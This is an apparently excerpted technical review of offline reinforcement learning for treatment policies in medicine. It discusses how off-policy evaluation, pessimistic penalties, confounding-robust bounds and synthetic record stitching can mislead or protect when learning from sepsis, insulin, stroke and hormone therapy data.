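Suppose 23 of the 24 matching patients received doses with a propensity of 0.3 at each of five decisions, so each has a weight of 412. The last patient received doses with a propensity of 0.1 at all five, so that patient's weight is 100,000. The effective sample size is then 1.2, and that one patient has 91% of the total weight in the estimate.

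Something close to this happened in the sepsis study by Pei and colleagues, where one patient out of 500 carried two thirds of the total weight. The study had capped the ratio for each decision, and the cap took effect at 47% of decisions. Larger datasets don't necessarily help. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated policies for antithrombotic drugs, which prevent blood clots, on a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. For one policy trained by conservative Q-learning (CQL), the largest weight was almost 10¹⁵.

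Fewer decisions help. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) trained policies on MIMIC-III with time steps of one, two, four and eight hours. An 80-hour record contains 80 decisions at one-hour steps and ten at eight-hour steps. The table includes the policies they trained with a nearest-neighbour model of clinicians' choices.

| Evaluation | Patients or stays | Effective sample size | Share |
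|---|---|---|---|
| Dexmedetomidine, Seoul | 2,531 | 3.3 | 0.13% |
| Sepsis, Pei and colleagues | 500 | 1.9 | 0.4% |
| Stroke registry | 44,894 | 94 | 0.21% |
| Sepsis, Sun and Tang, one-hour data | about 2,760 | 26–50 | 1–2% |
| Sepsis, Sun and Tang, eight-hour data | about 2,760 | 306–341 | 11–12% |

According to *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, a common rule of thumb asks for at least 10%. Only the eight-hour evaluations pass.

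Sun and Tang's figures are also higher because they softened the policies before testing them. A softened policy gives the recommended dose 90% of the time and copies the clinicians otherwise, so a disagreement multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1 instead of zero. This keeps more patients in the estimate, but the score is then for a policy that nobody intends to use. In a stay with 20 decisions, the softened policy has only a 12% chance of never copying the clinicians.

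A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* checks the sepsis data in a different way, by comparing patients' recorded characteristics after weighting. If the patients with the largest weights are younger than the rest, for example, the estimate partly reflects their age.

### Why fitted Q-evaluation can repeat the original error

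Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the collapse in sample size by learning Q-values for the policy under test. It adjusts Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where π(s′) is the dose the policy would give next. Because this target doesn't select the highest value, fitted Q-evaluation might seem free of the optimiser's curse, but this depends on the data.

Suppose an analyst runs Q-learning on a table of values until they stop changing, so that every Q(s, a) equals the average of r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). The learned policy π chooses the dose with the highest value, so maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) equals Q(s′, π(s′)), and the Q-values already satisfy the equation for fitted Q-evaluation. If the analyst uses that method to evaluate the policy on the same records, it returns the same inflated values. In the earlier example of four decisions among five equal doses, it would again predict 97% survival when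 the truth is 50%.

Evaluating on different patients would lower that estimate to 50% on average. But, like double Q-learning, it would leave most of the extrapolation error for doses that clinicians never gave. With CQL, the training and evaluation estimates are no longer identical, because fitted Q-evaluation leaves out the penalty, and evaluating a cautious policy requires less extrapolation. But a systematic error in how the analyst prepared the records can still affect both the policy and its score.

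Confidence intervals can give a false sense of precision. In Sun and Tang's results, the 95% intervals for fitted Q-evaluation are less than half a point wide on a 100-point scale, against about 3 to 10 points for weighted importance sampling. Yet 14 of the 32 fitted Q-evaluation estimates lie outside their own intervals, so relying on those intervals would be unwise.

Randomness in training adds further error. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026) trained CQL policies on 16,912 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV to test whether a knowledge graph, a structured database of medical facts, would improve sepsis treatment. In a single training run, adding the facts to the patient description appeared to lower the policy's value, while using them to adjust the reward appeared to raise it. Both effects were smaller than the variation among five runs that differed only in their random starting point, and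 neither replicated.

Comparing the two types of estimate can expose a problem. In the stroke study, fitted Q-evaluation and a doubly robust estimate differed by 0.055, above the study's limit of 0.02. Adjusting the reward for confounding reduced the gap to 0.007, within the limit. But agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement here, because two model-based estimates can agree when they share an error. The doubly robust estimate had its weights clipped at 10, and clipping weights that would otherwise reach 10¹⁵ makes the estimate more dependent on its outcome model.

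### Tuning the penalty by its score

Analysts often train policies with several penalty weights or thresholds and keep the one with the best retrospective score. This brings back the optimiser's curse, as does cross-validation for Pessimistic Policy Learning.

Sun and Tang tried eight thresholds for batch-constrained Q-learning with five random starting points, or 40 combinations for each time step. If 40 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent, equally large errors, the best score would be too high by about 2.2 standard errors. Policies evaluated on the same patients share much of their error, which would reduce this bias to about one standard error if the correlation between the errors were 0.8.

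The selection also tends to favour weak penalties, because their scores are noisier. Suppose a strong penalty gives a true survival rate of 80%, estimated with a standard error of 1 point, and a weak one gives 78%, with a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the weak penalty has the higher score 35% of the time. When it does, its score averages 83%, so it looks clearly better than the strong penalty although it is worse.

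Weighted importance sampling is more likely to give a policy a high score by chance when most patients survive. In Sun and Tang's data, 94.1% did. If a policy is no better than the clinicians and its score rests on two equally weighted patients, both will survive 89% of the time, giving a score of 100. The validation results fit this pattern, with scores close to 100 where the effective sample size was small and lower scores where it was larger.

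Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size and picked the policy with the highest score among those that met it. The minimum ranged from 40 to 300, depending on the time step and the method. They set these cutoffs by hand and acknowledge that there is no standard criterion. They then tested the selected policies on held-out patients.

The test showed that luck can affect the effective sample size as well as the score. Of the 16 selected policies trained with a neural-network model of clinicians' choices, nine had effective sample sizes below the cutoff in the test data. One had passed a cutoff of 70 during selection but had an effective sample size of only 2.2 in the test. Its score was 96.9, apparently well above the clinicians' 94.1. Analysts therefore need to recheck both figures on the final test patients. Only two of the 16 policies trained with the nearest-neighbour model fell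 below the cutoff, possibly because the same type of model both limited the policy's choices and supplied the propensities for the evaluation.

Many choices besides the penalty can influence the score. *Position* (2024), a critical review of reinforcement learning for sequences of treatments, found that algorithms' relative performance varied considerably with the evaluation method and how the reward was defined. Some algorithms did worse than random treatment or a model trained to imitate clinicians, and many earlier studies had left out such comparisons. An analyst who tries several rewards and evaluation methods and reports the best result adds to the selection bias, even if the penalty stays fixed.

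Recent studies still report their results in ways that make it hard to judge how far to trust them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* reports that a selected model, with a penalty weight of 0.0005 for departing from clinicians' choices, scored higher than the clinicians on three types of estimate. Agreement among the three would be more reassuring if they relied on separate patients and assumptions. In *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, the confidence intervals for imitation and two cautious methods, CQL and batch-constrained Q-learning, overlapped, so the scores gave little reason to prefer either cautious method to imitation.

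### Does a shorter time step give a better sepsis policy?

Nearly all sepsis studies follow the AI Clinician in using four-hour steps, although critics have long argued that a patient can deteriorate much faster than that. Sun and Tang tested whether the step size matters by comparing four sizes on the same 18,377 stays. They adjusted the dose levels to match each step size and translated each policy's recommendations so that they could test it on data with any of the four.

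They conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies trained with the nearest-neighbour model had the best overall performance and stability, but the evidence is weak. On one-hour data, the two-hour policy scored 96.3 (95% interval 94.1 to 98.0) and the eight-hour policy 93.3 (91.6 to 96.4). The four-hour policy had the highest score, 97.6, but also the smallest effective sample size. On four-hour data, all four policies scored within 0.6 points of each other. Across both ways of modelling the clinicians, only three of the 32 intervals for weighted importance sampling lay entirely above the clinicians' score.

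These scores are too imprecise to rule out a real difference. A retrospective test can also miss the harm from coarse time steps if it uses equally coarse data. To find out whether it does, researchers need a setting where they can give the recommended doses and see the results.

### Simulated patients

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) built simulators of individual sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Each simulator combines simplified equations for the patient's physiology with a neural network that corrects them to fit the patient's record. The main outcome is the SOFA score, where lower is better.

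Wang and colleagues compared three methods that learn from fixed data. The plain method is a deep Q-network with no penalty. CQL adds its usual penalty, with a weight of 5. "Guarded" CQL adds a further penalty when the combination of patient state and dose is farther from the centre of the data than about half the greatest distance found in the data. They trained each method on simulated data from the test patient, from ten similar patients, or from 100 patients, then tested the policies on ten patients for 96 simulated hours.

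| Training data | Plain | CQL | Guarded CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own | 7.81 | 6.55 | 5.82 |
| Ten similar patients | 7.74 | 7.57 | 7.00 |
| 100 patients | 9.34 | 6.98 | 7.06 |

The figures are average final SOFA scores. Both cautious methods did better than the plain one at every level, which is more direct evidence for a penalty than the clinical studies provide. When trained on the patients' own data, the plain method's choices were also furthest from the recorded combinations of state and dose, and guarded CQL's were closest. Guarded CQL's advantage over ordinary CQL is less certain. It disappears with data from 100 patients, which is the most realistic case because a hospital has no large set of past treatment records for a newly admitted patient. Scores varied by about one point between patients, so a difference of 0.08 is not meaningful.

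No method matched the policy that produced the data, which achieved an average final SOFA score of 5.16. That policy learned by experimenting on each patient's own simulator, so it was much better informed than a clinician could be. Learning from such a policy's decisions favoured methods that stay close to them, as in POLAR's simulation. In a second simulator, for patients with low blood pressure, guarded CQL trained on each patient's own data did better than the policy that learned by experimenting there. It kept blood pressure at or above 65 mmHg 86% of the time, compared with 78%, though results varied widely among the ten patients.

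The simulators also extrapolate. Wang and colleagues fitted each one to a single patient's record, which contains only the doses that patient received. The simulated response to any other dose comes from the assumed physiology and the neural network's correction. If both underestimate the harm of a rare dose, a policy that chooses that dose can still score well in the simulator. Wang and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to draw direct conclusions about real patients.

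### A simulated trial in which retrospective scores missed the harm

Frost and colleagues used a more established simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies of insulin delivery. Their version has 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They used it to test binning, which means averaging irregular records into fixed time steps. Of the 50 studies in their review, 43 had used some form of binning or similar resampling.

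The first analysis used data from 12,238 real patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV. When glucose rose too high, clinicians typically increased the insulin 14 minutes later, so both events usually fell into the same time step. The recommended way of binning pairs each dose with measurements from the previous step, so that the model can't use measurements taken after the dose. The high glucose that prompted the increase then appears to follow it, as if the insulin had caused it. Even with one-hour steps, this reversal affected more than 70% of the pairs of high glucose readings and insulin increases.

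In the simulator, a competent but imperfect policy stood in for the clinician, changing the insulin rate at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. Frost and colleagues recorded its decisions and used them to train policies by imitation, CQL and implicit Q-learning. They applied each method to the original records, to records binned into two-hour or four-hour steps, and to records split into ten-minute steps. They then tested the policies on virtual patients who were not in the training data.

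When trained on the original records, CQL and implicit Q-learning clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. When trained on records binned into four-hour steps, all three methods did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than when trained on the original records. Policies trained to imitate the binned data nearly always ended with glucose so extreme that the simulation stopped. Judged by a support constraint, imitation is the most cautious approach, but it offered no protection here because the binned records misrepresented what the clinician had done.

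Fitted Q-evaluation predicted that policies trained on binned data would achieve returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the clinician's, but they actually only matched the clinician or did worse. The evaluation model was trained on the same binned records as the policies, so it repeated their errors. Its predictions were reasonably accurate for CQL and implicit Q-learning trained on the original records. The method can therefore work when the data faithfully represent the decisions, but we can't tell from the score alone whether they do.

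The effect may differ in size in hospitals. Frost and colleagues made the intervals between decisions random, whereas clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates. They also note that a simulator with few measurements may be unusually sensitive to lost information. The result is still a reason to doubt retrospective comparisons of time steps, such as Sun and Tang's, and the scores of the many sepsis policies trained and tested on the same four-hour steps.

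### Trials with real patients

Only one of the three prospective trials in Frost and colleagues' review concerned drug doses. That 2023 trial tested RL-DITR, a reinforcement learning system for insulin dosing in type 2 diabetes. It was a proof-of-concept trial of glucose control, so it did not test whether the system prevents deaths or long-term complications. Of the other two trials, one tested controllers for deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease, and the other, a 2026 pilot study, tested a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. None tested a policy for sepsis, ventilation or sedation.

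Glucose responds within hours, so a small trial can measure it many times in each patient. Trials of mortality need far more patients. The Michigan study of diuretics estimated that its policy would reduce mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%. A randomised trial with 80% power to detect that difference would need about 70,000 patients, most of whom would receive the same treatment whichever group they were in.

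Randomising only patients for whom the policy and the clinicians disagree would be more efficient. In the two clinical states where the Michigan policy departed from usual practice, estimated mortality was 3.8% under the clinicians and 2.2% under the policy. A trial restricted to those patients would need about 3,600 of them, assuming the retrospective estimate is correct. It would need about 16,000 if the true benefit were half as large.

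## What caution costs and what it leaves unprotected

Shrinkage, lower confidence bounds, support constraints and value penalties can all stop a system from recommending a treatment with few records. If that treatment is the best one, patients get a worse one instead. These methods also give little protection against choosing a common treatment that looks better than it is because of factors missing from the records.

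### When the rarely used drug is the best one

In the three-drug example, the little-studied drug C has a true benefit of 3, compared with 5 for A and B. The table also includes the case where C's true benefit is 9. Losses are average regret, in recoveries per 100 patients.

| Rule | C chosen if worth 3 | Loss | C chosen if worth 9 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 31% | 0.6 | 75% | 1.0 |
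| Highest posterior mean | 7% | 0.1 | 28% | 2.9 |
| Highest 95% lower bound | 4% | 0.1 | 27% | 2.9 |

The lower bound yields about 0.5 more recoveries than the plug-in rule if C is the worst drug and about 1.9 fewer if it is the best. If these are the only two possibilities, the plug-in rule does better on average once the chance that C is worth 9 exceeds about 22%. A hospital that considers giving a worse drug twice as bad as missing an equally large benefit would raise that threshold to 36%.

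Whether caution helps patients therefore depends on how good rarely used drugs tend to be. Suppose the true benefits of drugs like C follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. If the mean is 4, patients gain an average of 4.9 recoveries under the plug-in rule and 5.0 under the lower bound. If the mean is 6, the figures are 5.8 and 5.3. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that ranking by posterior mean is at least as good on average as pessimism when the analyst knows the distribution of true benefits.

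Caution is easier to justify when the standard treatment works well. If 90% of patients recover on it, an alternative can raise the recovery rate by at most 10 percentage points but could lower it by as much as 90. If only 10% recover, the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Caution is also easier to justify for an irreversible operation than for a drug that doctors can stop after an hour.

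*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) defends pessimism in healthcare on the usual ground that it favours treatments with scientific evidence over ones that look effective in limited data. But the number of records of a treatment in a database only measures how often doctors used it there. A drug that is rarely used in one hospital can be well supported by trials elsewhere, and a penalty based on that hospital's records will not account for those trials unless the analyst adds them, for instance through the prior.

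### Why worst-case theory does not settle the matter

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied the choice between treatments when each has a fixed number of recorded patients, nᵢ. They compared rules that pick the treatment with the highest value of

average outcome + α / √nᵢ.

A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the plug-in rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule, which favours treatments with few records. A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has smaller worst-case regret. Xiao and colleagues prove that all three kinds of rule are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α is not too large in either direction. In the worst case, regret depends on the treatment with the fewest records, which may be much better or much worse than it looks.

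For example, suppose the benefit of one drug is known exactly and the estimate for another has a standard error of 5. If the uncertain drug is truly 5 points better, a rule based on the 95% lower bound misses it 74% of the time. If it is truly 5 points worse, a rule based on the upper bound picks it 74% of the time. The plug-in rule picks the worse drug 16% of the time in both cases. Over all possible differences between the two drugs, the largest average regret is 4.2 points for the lower-bound and upper-bound rules and 0.85 for the plug-in rule. These values are equivalent under the theorem, which disregards constant factors, but a fivefold difference in regret would matter to patients.

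The advantage shifts towards the pessimistic rule as the number of treatments grows. That rule does well if just one good treatment has plenty of data, whereas the optimistic rule needs plenty of data on every treatment worse than a given good one, so that none of them can look better by chance. Xiao and colleagues suppose that a random subset of the treatments has unlimited data and the rest have one patient each. When five of ten treatments have unlimited data, the pessimistic rule has a better regret guarantee than the optimistic rule in at least 99.6% of cases. In their simulations, the pessimistic rule was also the best of the three in a growing share of cases as they added treatments. But doctors don't choose at random which treatments to use often. Pessimism does even better if they usually know which treatments work, but it does badly if they have neglected all the good ones.

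Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule comes close to the best possible result in every situation. For any rule, there is a situation in which its regret is many times that of another minimax-optimal rule, and the ratio grows without limit as data accumulate. This is less serious than it sounds, because both regrets shrink towards zero in the situations used for the proof.

They then propose a criterion that does favour pessimism. It divides a rule's regret by the difficulty of the situation, defined as the error in estimating the best treatment's value when the analyst already knows which treatment is best. By this measure, the pessimistic rule is close to optimal, while the ratios for the plug-in and optimistic rules can become arbitrarily large. The idea resembles the guarantee in Pessimistic Policy Learning, where regret depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

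The criterion gives little weight to pessimism's main weakness. If the best treatment has few records, its value is hard to estimate, so the criterion counts the situation as difficult and allows a large regret. Xiao and colleagues themselves say that the result only characterises pessimism, as a rule that helps when the data are good enough to predict the best treatment's value.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) replaces the penalty with what it calls a neutral Bayesian principle, a middle way between optimism and pessimism.

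### Patients with few records

A rule that penalises uncertainty can give two groups different care even if the same drug is best for both. Suppose 60% of patients in each group recover on drug B and 50% on drug A, and the analyst estimates recovery separately for each group. The numbers are invented, and the percentages use a normal approximation.

| Group | Took A | Took B | Plug-in rule picks B | 95% lower bound picks B |
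|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,600 | 400 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Small, same share on B | 80 | 20 | 79% | 54% |
| Small, half that share on B | 90 | 10 | 73% | 34% |

The small group does worse under both rules because its data are noisier, but using the lower bound widens the gap. In the last row, doctors gave the better drug to this group half as often as to the large group, and under the lower-bound rule the small group would usually still not get it.

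Analysts could instead shrink the small group's estimates towards the large group's. If they assume that the drug's advantage typically differs between groups by about 5 points, they will almost always recommend B to the small group. They would still do so if B actually lowered recovery in that group by 10 points, because ten patients on B are too few to outweigh the prior.

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describes how giving a group fewer resources can become self-perpetuating, because the group's recorded benefit may fall, which then seems to justify giving it less in future. Zhao does not measure how often this happens. To measure a penalty's effect on such groups, researchers would need to compare the groups' results with and without the penalty. The ventilator study of conservative Q-learning (CQL) made that comparison for patients with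 unusual measurements, who were not necessarily from groups that doctors had under-treated. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025) includes diagnostics for auditing subgroups, which could support such a comparison. Zhao warns that subgroup results need their own measures of uncertainty, because a noisy finding of no difference does not mean that the groups benefit equally.

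Caution doesn't always preserve past practice. The Michigan diuretic policy still departed from it in two clinical states, because both options were common there.

### A common treatment that looks better than it is

Suppose 10,000 patients each took one of two equally good drugs, A or B. Half were frail, but nobody recorded which ones. On either drug, 70% of the fit patients and 40% of the frail ones recovered. Doctors gave drug B to 70% of the fit patients and 30% of the frail ones.

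Each drug then has 5,000 patients. The recovery rate is 61% on drug B and 49% on drug A, although both drugs would achieve 55% if everyone took them. The false difference of 12 points is about 12 standard errors. The lower confidence bound for each drug is about a point below its estimate, so B still ranks first. Each drug has enough patients to pass any reasonable minimum count, and CQL gives both the same penalty because the records show a propensity of one half for each. As Zhao points out, methods such as CQL reduce extrapolation but cannot repair a comparison that the data do not support.

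Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, are cautious in a different way. They look for a policy that would do at least as well as a baseline, such as the current standard of care, under any hidden confounding up to a chosen strength.

The analyst first estimates each patient's propensity e from the record, then chooses a limit Γ of 1 or more. The assumption is that hidden factors multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ:

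1/Γ ≤ [e* / (1 − e*)] / [e / (1 − e)] ≤ Γ,

where e* is the true propensity given the hidden factors. With Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the example, e is 0.5 and e* is 0.7 or 0.3, so Γ has to be at least 2.33.

Inverse propensity weighting would give each patient the weight w = 1/e. The limit on the odds turns this single weight into a range:

1 + (w − 1)/Γ ≤ W ≤ 1 + Γ(w − 1).

In the example, w is 2 and the range runs from 1.43 to 3.33. For each candidate policy, the algorithm finds the weights within these ranges that make the policy look worst compared with the baseline. Kallus and Zhou show that this requires little more than sorting the patients by how much each one's outcome counts for or against the policy. Patients on one side of a cutoff then get their lowest permitted weight, and the rest get their highest. The algorithm adjusts the policy to improve its worst case,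 finds the worst weights for the new policy, and repeats. If no policy beats the baseline in the worst case, it returns the baseline.

The baseline here is drug A for everyone, and the candidate is drug B for everyone. The worst-case weights are low for patients who recovered on B and high for those who did not, which lowers B's recovery rate from 61% to 40%. The opposite weights for patients on A raise its rate from 49% to 69%. In the worst case, switching to B would lower the recovery rate by 29 percentage points, so the method keeps A.

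It would switch to B if Γ were below 1.28, because the worst-case gain from B would then be positive. A hidden factor with Γ = 1.28 would change a patient's chance of receiving B from 50% to 56%, so even fairly weak confounding could account for the whole 12-point difference. More records would not change this, because Γ limits bias, not sampling error.

Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of patients. The guarantee holds only if Γ is large enough and the true propensity of every treatment is not too close to zero.

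### Hormone therapy, tested against a trial

The Women's Health Initiative ran an observational study and a randomised trial of hormone replacement therapy at the same time. In the observational study, women who took hormones had 40 to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, heart disease rose among women on hormones, and the investigators stopped the hormone arm early. The results probably conflicted partly because women who chose the therapy tended to have healthier habits.

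Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women from the trial. The baseline was to treat nobody. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, where lower is better, minus an artificial bonus for treatment to represent its other benefits. They varied the bonus to see when robustness helped.

| Bonus for treatment | Ordinary weighting | Robust policy |
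|---|---|---|
| Small | Worse than treating nobody | Treats almost nobody, so no harm and no gain |
| About 0.7 to 1 | Worse than treating nobody | Better than treating nobody, for moderate Γ |
| About 1 to 1.5 | Better than treating nobody | Worse than ordinary weighting, because it treats too few |

This kind of caution can also mean withholding a useful treatment. The robust policy was clearly the best choice only within a narrow range, and the outcome was partly artificial, so the results show how the method behaves but can't guide hormone treatment.

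Γ can't be estimated from the data, so analysts have to use judgement to choose it. Kallus and Zhou suggest omitting each recorded characteristic in turn and seeing how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, omitting any characteristic other than a strong predictor such as age changed the odds by a factor of at most about 1.2. A policy trained with Γ = 1.14 appeared safe against confounding of that size, while one trained with Γ = 1.05 could do substantial harm. But a hidden factor may be stronger than any recorded one, as healthy habits might have been here.

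### Tighter bounds

Two later papers criticise the original method as too pessimistic. In the example of 10,000 patients, half took each drug, so the true weights must average 2 among the patients on each drug. Kallus and Zhou's calculation rescales the weights afterwards but doesn't impose this average, so it allows some combinations of weights that can't occur. Imposing the average reduces the worst-case loss from switching to B from 29 points to 20, but the Γ at which the recommendation flips rises only from 1.28 to 1.31.

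*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the tightest possible bound and a more precise way to estimate it. The paper's simulations gave both robust methods the correct Γ. The table shows the gain over assigning treatment at random, in units of the simulated outcome.

| True Γ | Doubly robust, no protection | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
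|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The new method did much better than the unprotected one under strong confounding, but slightly worse when Γ was 2. The strongest confounding settings are extreme, since a Γ of 16 could change a 50% chance of treatment to 94%.

Hess and colleagues also used the International Stroke Trial, which had randomised patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. To create hidden confounding, they removed from the training data 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then deleted the blood pressure column. Of the methods compared, theirs gave the longest estimated time to death, and it did best with Γ = 24. If the four treatments were equally common and half of the patients had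 above-average pressure, a Γ of about 2 would have covered the distortion. Γ therefore seems to have worked partly as an ordinary tuning parameter. Hospitals have no trial data for finding its best value, and picking the best of many values would bring back the optimiser's curse.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives similar bounds for choices between treatment and no treatment. Applying the bounds to two American social programmes showed that robustness doesn't always mean treating fewer people. In a job-training study, the ordinary policy trained nearly everyone and the robust one was more selective. For Head Start, a preschool programme, the ordinary policy enrolled no children and the robust one enrolled the more disadvantaged.

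All these methods concern a single decision. In a sequence of decisions, the distortions multiply. If hidden factors can make each weight too small by a factor of up to 1.28, the product of the weights over five decisions can be too small by a factor of 3.4.

### Randomising and deferring

Randomisation deals with both problems, because it adds records on the rare treatment and removes hidden confounding among the patients who take part. If drug C's standard error of 5 comes from 40 patients, giving C to another 120 randomly selected patients would halve that error.

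| | C worth 3 | C worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries among the 120, compared with drug A | 2.4 fewer | 4.8 more |
| Lower bound picks C before | 4% | 27% |
| Lower bound picks C after | 3% | 64% |

If C is the best drug, the benefit to later patients soon outweighs any loss during the study. But doctors can only randomise patients if they don't already know which treatment is better. They couldn't ethically test a painkiller on people with heart failure if they avoid it because it harms those patients. Zhao recommends micro-randomised trials, which randomise the same person many times, for frequent, low-risk decisions such as phone messages that encourage exercise. Randomising patients this often would be unethical for many hospital treatments.

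Deferring to the clinician suits cases where the data can't separate the options, because clinicians can see things the record omits, such as frailty. For social programmes, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* similarly suggests letting people choose their own treatment when the bounds are too wide to justify assigning it, since this can make use of what only they know. But deferral preserves any past under-treatment and, unlike randomisation, adds no unconfounded data.

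Doctors may accept, modify or ignore a recommendation, so Zhao argues that studies are really evaluating the joint policy of doctor and system. Studies should specify when doctors can override the system and how the analysis will treat those cases. They should also check whether the recommendations change the records that will train later versions.

### Filling the gaps with synthetic patients

A third option is to generate the missing records. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this by joining pieces of real patients' records. The algorithm takes one patient who did badly and one who did well, and looks for a moment when their measurements were similar. If it finds one, it attaches the second patient's later course to the first patient's earlier one. If no two moments are similar enough, a neural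 network generates a short series of states to connect the two records, and two further models predict the treatments and rewards for those states.

They tested the method on EpiCare, a simulator of eight invented diseases, using CQL to learn the policies. Scores are average total rewards.

| Training data | 131,072 courses of treatment | 1,024 courses of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 54.4 | 15.8 |
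| With courses generated from scratch by a diffusion model | 38.5 | 12.1 |
| With stitched courses | 57.9 | 35.6 |
| With stitched courses and generated connections | 58.1 | 40.1 |

Stitching helped greatly when data were scarce, while courses generated from scratch lowered the scores. Shin and colleagues report better results than competing methods on the MIMIC-III sepsis records, but they measured those results by off-policy estimates and agreement with clinicians' doses, neither of which can establish a benefit to patients.

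They argue that stitched records are safe because every step in them is close to a recorded one. They judge closeness with a similarity score that compares only recorded measurements. Two patients with similar measurements may differ in frailty, in which case the stitched record can show a frail patient recovering like a fit one. As printed, the method also doesn't check that the two patients received the same treatment at the point where it joins their records, so the new record can pair one patient's dose with the other's response.

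Stitching can also defeat the safeguards against rare treatments. In the earlier example of a support constraint, only five of 1,000 similar patients received dose C, and all five survived. The algorithm is more likely to select patients who did well, so it might use each of the five in ten stitched records. Dose C would then appear to have 55 patients and a survival rate of 100%, although the records would still contain only five real outcomes on that dose. It would pass a minimum count of 50, and CQL, with the same penalty weight as before, would rank it first instead of last.
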